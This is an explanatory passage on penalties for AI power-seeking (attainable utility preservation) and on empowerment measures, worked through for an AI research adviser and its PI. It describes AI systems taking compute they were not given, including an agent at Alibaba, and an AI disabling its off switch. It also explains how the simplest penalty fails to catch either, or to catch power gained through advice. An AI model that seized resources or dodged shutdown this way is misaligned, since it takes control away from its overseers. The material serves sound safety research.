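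The designer gives the AI a main goal and a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals, which can be random. Before acting, the AI estimates how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal after the action and how well it could achieve it after doing nothing. The penalty adds up the differences:

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

*Q*ᵢ is the most reward the AI could get from then on if auxiliary goal *i* were its only goal, counting later rewards a little less. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing. The AI then tries to maximize

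*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*),

where *R* is the reward for its main goal and *λ* sets how cautious it is. Scale is usually the sum of the *Q*ᵢ after doing nothing, so the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter.

Suppose an AI has two auxiliary goals and could get 10 from each after doing nothing, so penalties are divided by 20. Measuring a sample is worth 1.0 for its main goal and lowers one auxiliary value to 9.5, for a penalty of 0.5/20, or 0.025. Giving itself another 100 GPU-hours is worth 1.3 but raises the auxiliary values to 15 and 14, for a penalty of 9/20, or 0.45. With *λ* = 1, the measurement scores 0.975 and the GPU-hours score 0.85, so the AI measures the sample. With *λ* = 0.5, the scores are about 0.99 and 1.08, so it takes the GPU-hours.

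The outcome therefore depends on *λ*, and Overman and Bayati (2026) point out in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that the original method has no principled way to set it. The method also requires the AI to work out the best it could do for every auxiliary goal, which is much harder in a laboratory than in the simple grid worlds where Turner and colleagues tested it. In those tests, five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behavior, but an AI with *λ* above 1 never finished a task by reaching its target.

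The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an AI that disables its off switch can achieve more of almost any goal than one that people have turned off. If only losses counted, the AI could disable the switch without a penalty.

Even so, the simplest version of the method failed to protect the off switch. In one example, the AI has two steps to disable the switch before people shut it down. Disabling it on the first step looks barely different from doing nothing, because the AI could still disable it on the second. With Turner and colleagues' default settings, the penalty is 1, whereas comparing the action with an actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250. They suggest looking several steps ahead and assuming the AI does nothing in the meantime.

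### What a penalty on power would do to research

This kind of penalty would affect some ordinary research decisions in awkward ways. The table shows the likely penalty if the method worked as intended.

| The AI's action | Likely penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Runs one cheap experiment | Small | It can do almost everything it could before |
| Gives itself more GPU-hours or a new login | Large | It could pursue many other goals better |
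| Spends its whole budget on one excellent experiment | Large | It can no longer do much else |
| Invents a faster general-purpose instrument that it will use | Large | It could pursue many other goals better |
| Persuades the PI to move another team to a new question | Possibly small | Its own abilities may not change |

The penalty would discourage the AI from taking compute it wasn't given, as the agent at Alibaba did. It would also discourage the AI from using up a budget that the PI wanted it to spend, and from making discoveries that help with many problems at once. Designers could reduce the effect on budgeted spending by comparing each action with normal spending instead of with doing nothing. The effect on discoveries is harder to avoid, because a discovery that is useful for many purposes is usually useful for the AI's purposes too.

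The last row matters most for an adviser. Moving a team of ten people to a new question may be the most important thing an AI does all year. But if the team's work doesn't affect what the AI can do later, this penalty would be very small.

In principle, advice that brings the AI more power should count. If the AI asks for 100 GPU-hours and expects the PI to agree, the request increases what the AI can achieve. But the simplest version of the method would mostly miss this, for the same reason it missed the off switch. An AI that doesn't ask now could still ask a minute later, so asking now seems to change very little.

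Empowerment can measure the influence of advice if the calculation includes the PI's response. Suppose the AI recommends a set of 8 wells and the PI rejects one plan in ten, whatever it contains. The AI then has 90% of the 21.6 bits, or about 19.4, although it can't operate anything. But *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that the standard definition counts only influence the agent can observe. An adviser that never found out what people did with its recommendations would score zero, even if they followed every one.

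Whether ambitious research requires an AI to gain power depends on what counts as power. If power includes influence over what people do, the AI needs it, because advice can't improve research unless people follow it. A strict limit on that influence would block good advisers as well as dangerous ones. If power means the AI's own accounts, logins and authority to change limits, research can make a lot of progress without it. The main drawback is delay, which matters little for experiments that take days but a lot for those that take minutes.

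A laboratory could also measure what people can still do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates the empowerment of a person who acts alongside a robot, given how the robot behaves. By a similar calculation, a PI who can choose among four plans has two bits of choice, while one who can only accept or reject a single plan has one. An adviser that offered fewer alternatives would reduce the PI's choice, even if the adviser's permissions stayed the same.

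But this measures what the PI could do, so a PI who approves everything unread keeps the full score. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses a different measure for AI agents, based on how much their actual choices affect what happens next. Applied to a PI's yes-or-no decisions, it would give zero bits to a PI who always says yes, because an answer that never varies carries no information. A PI who turned down one plan in ten would score about 0.47 bits per decision, whether or not those were the right plans to turn down.
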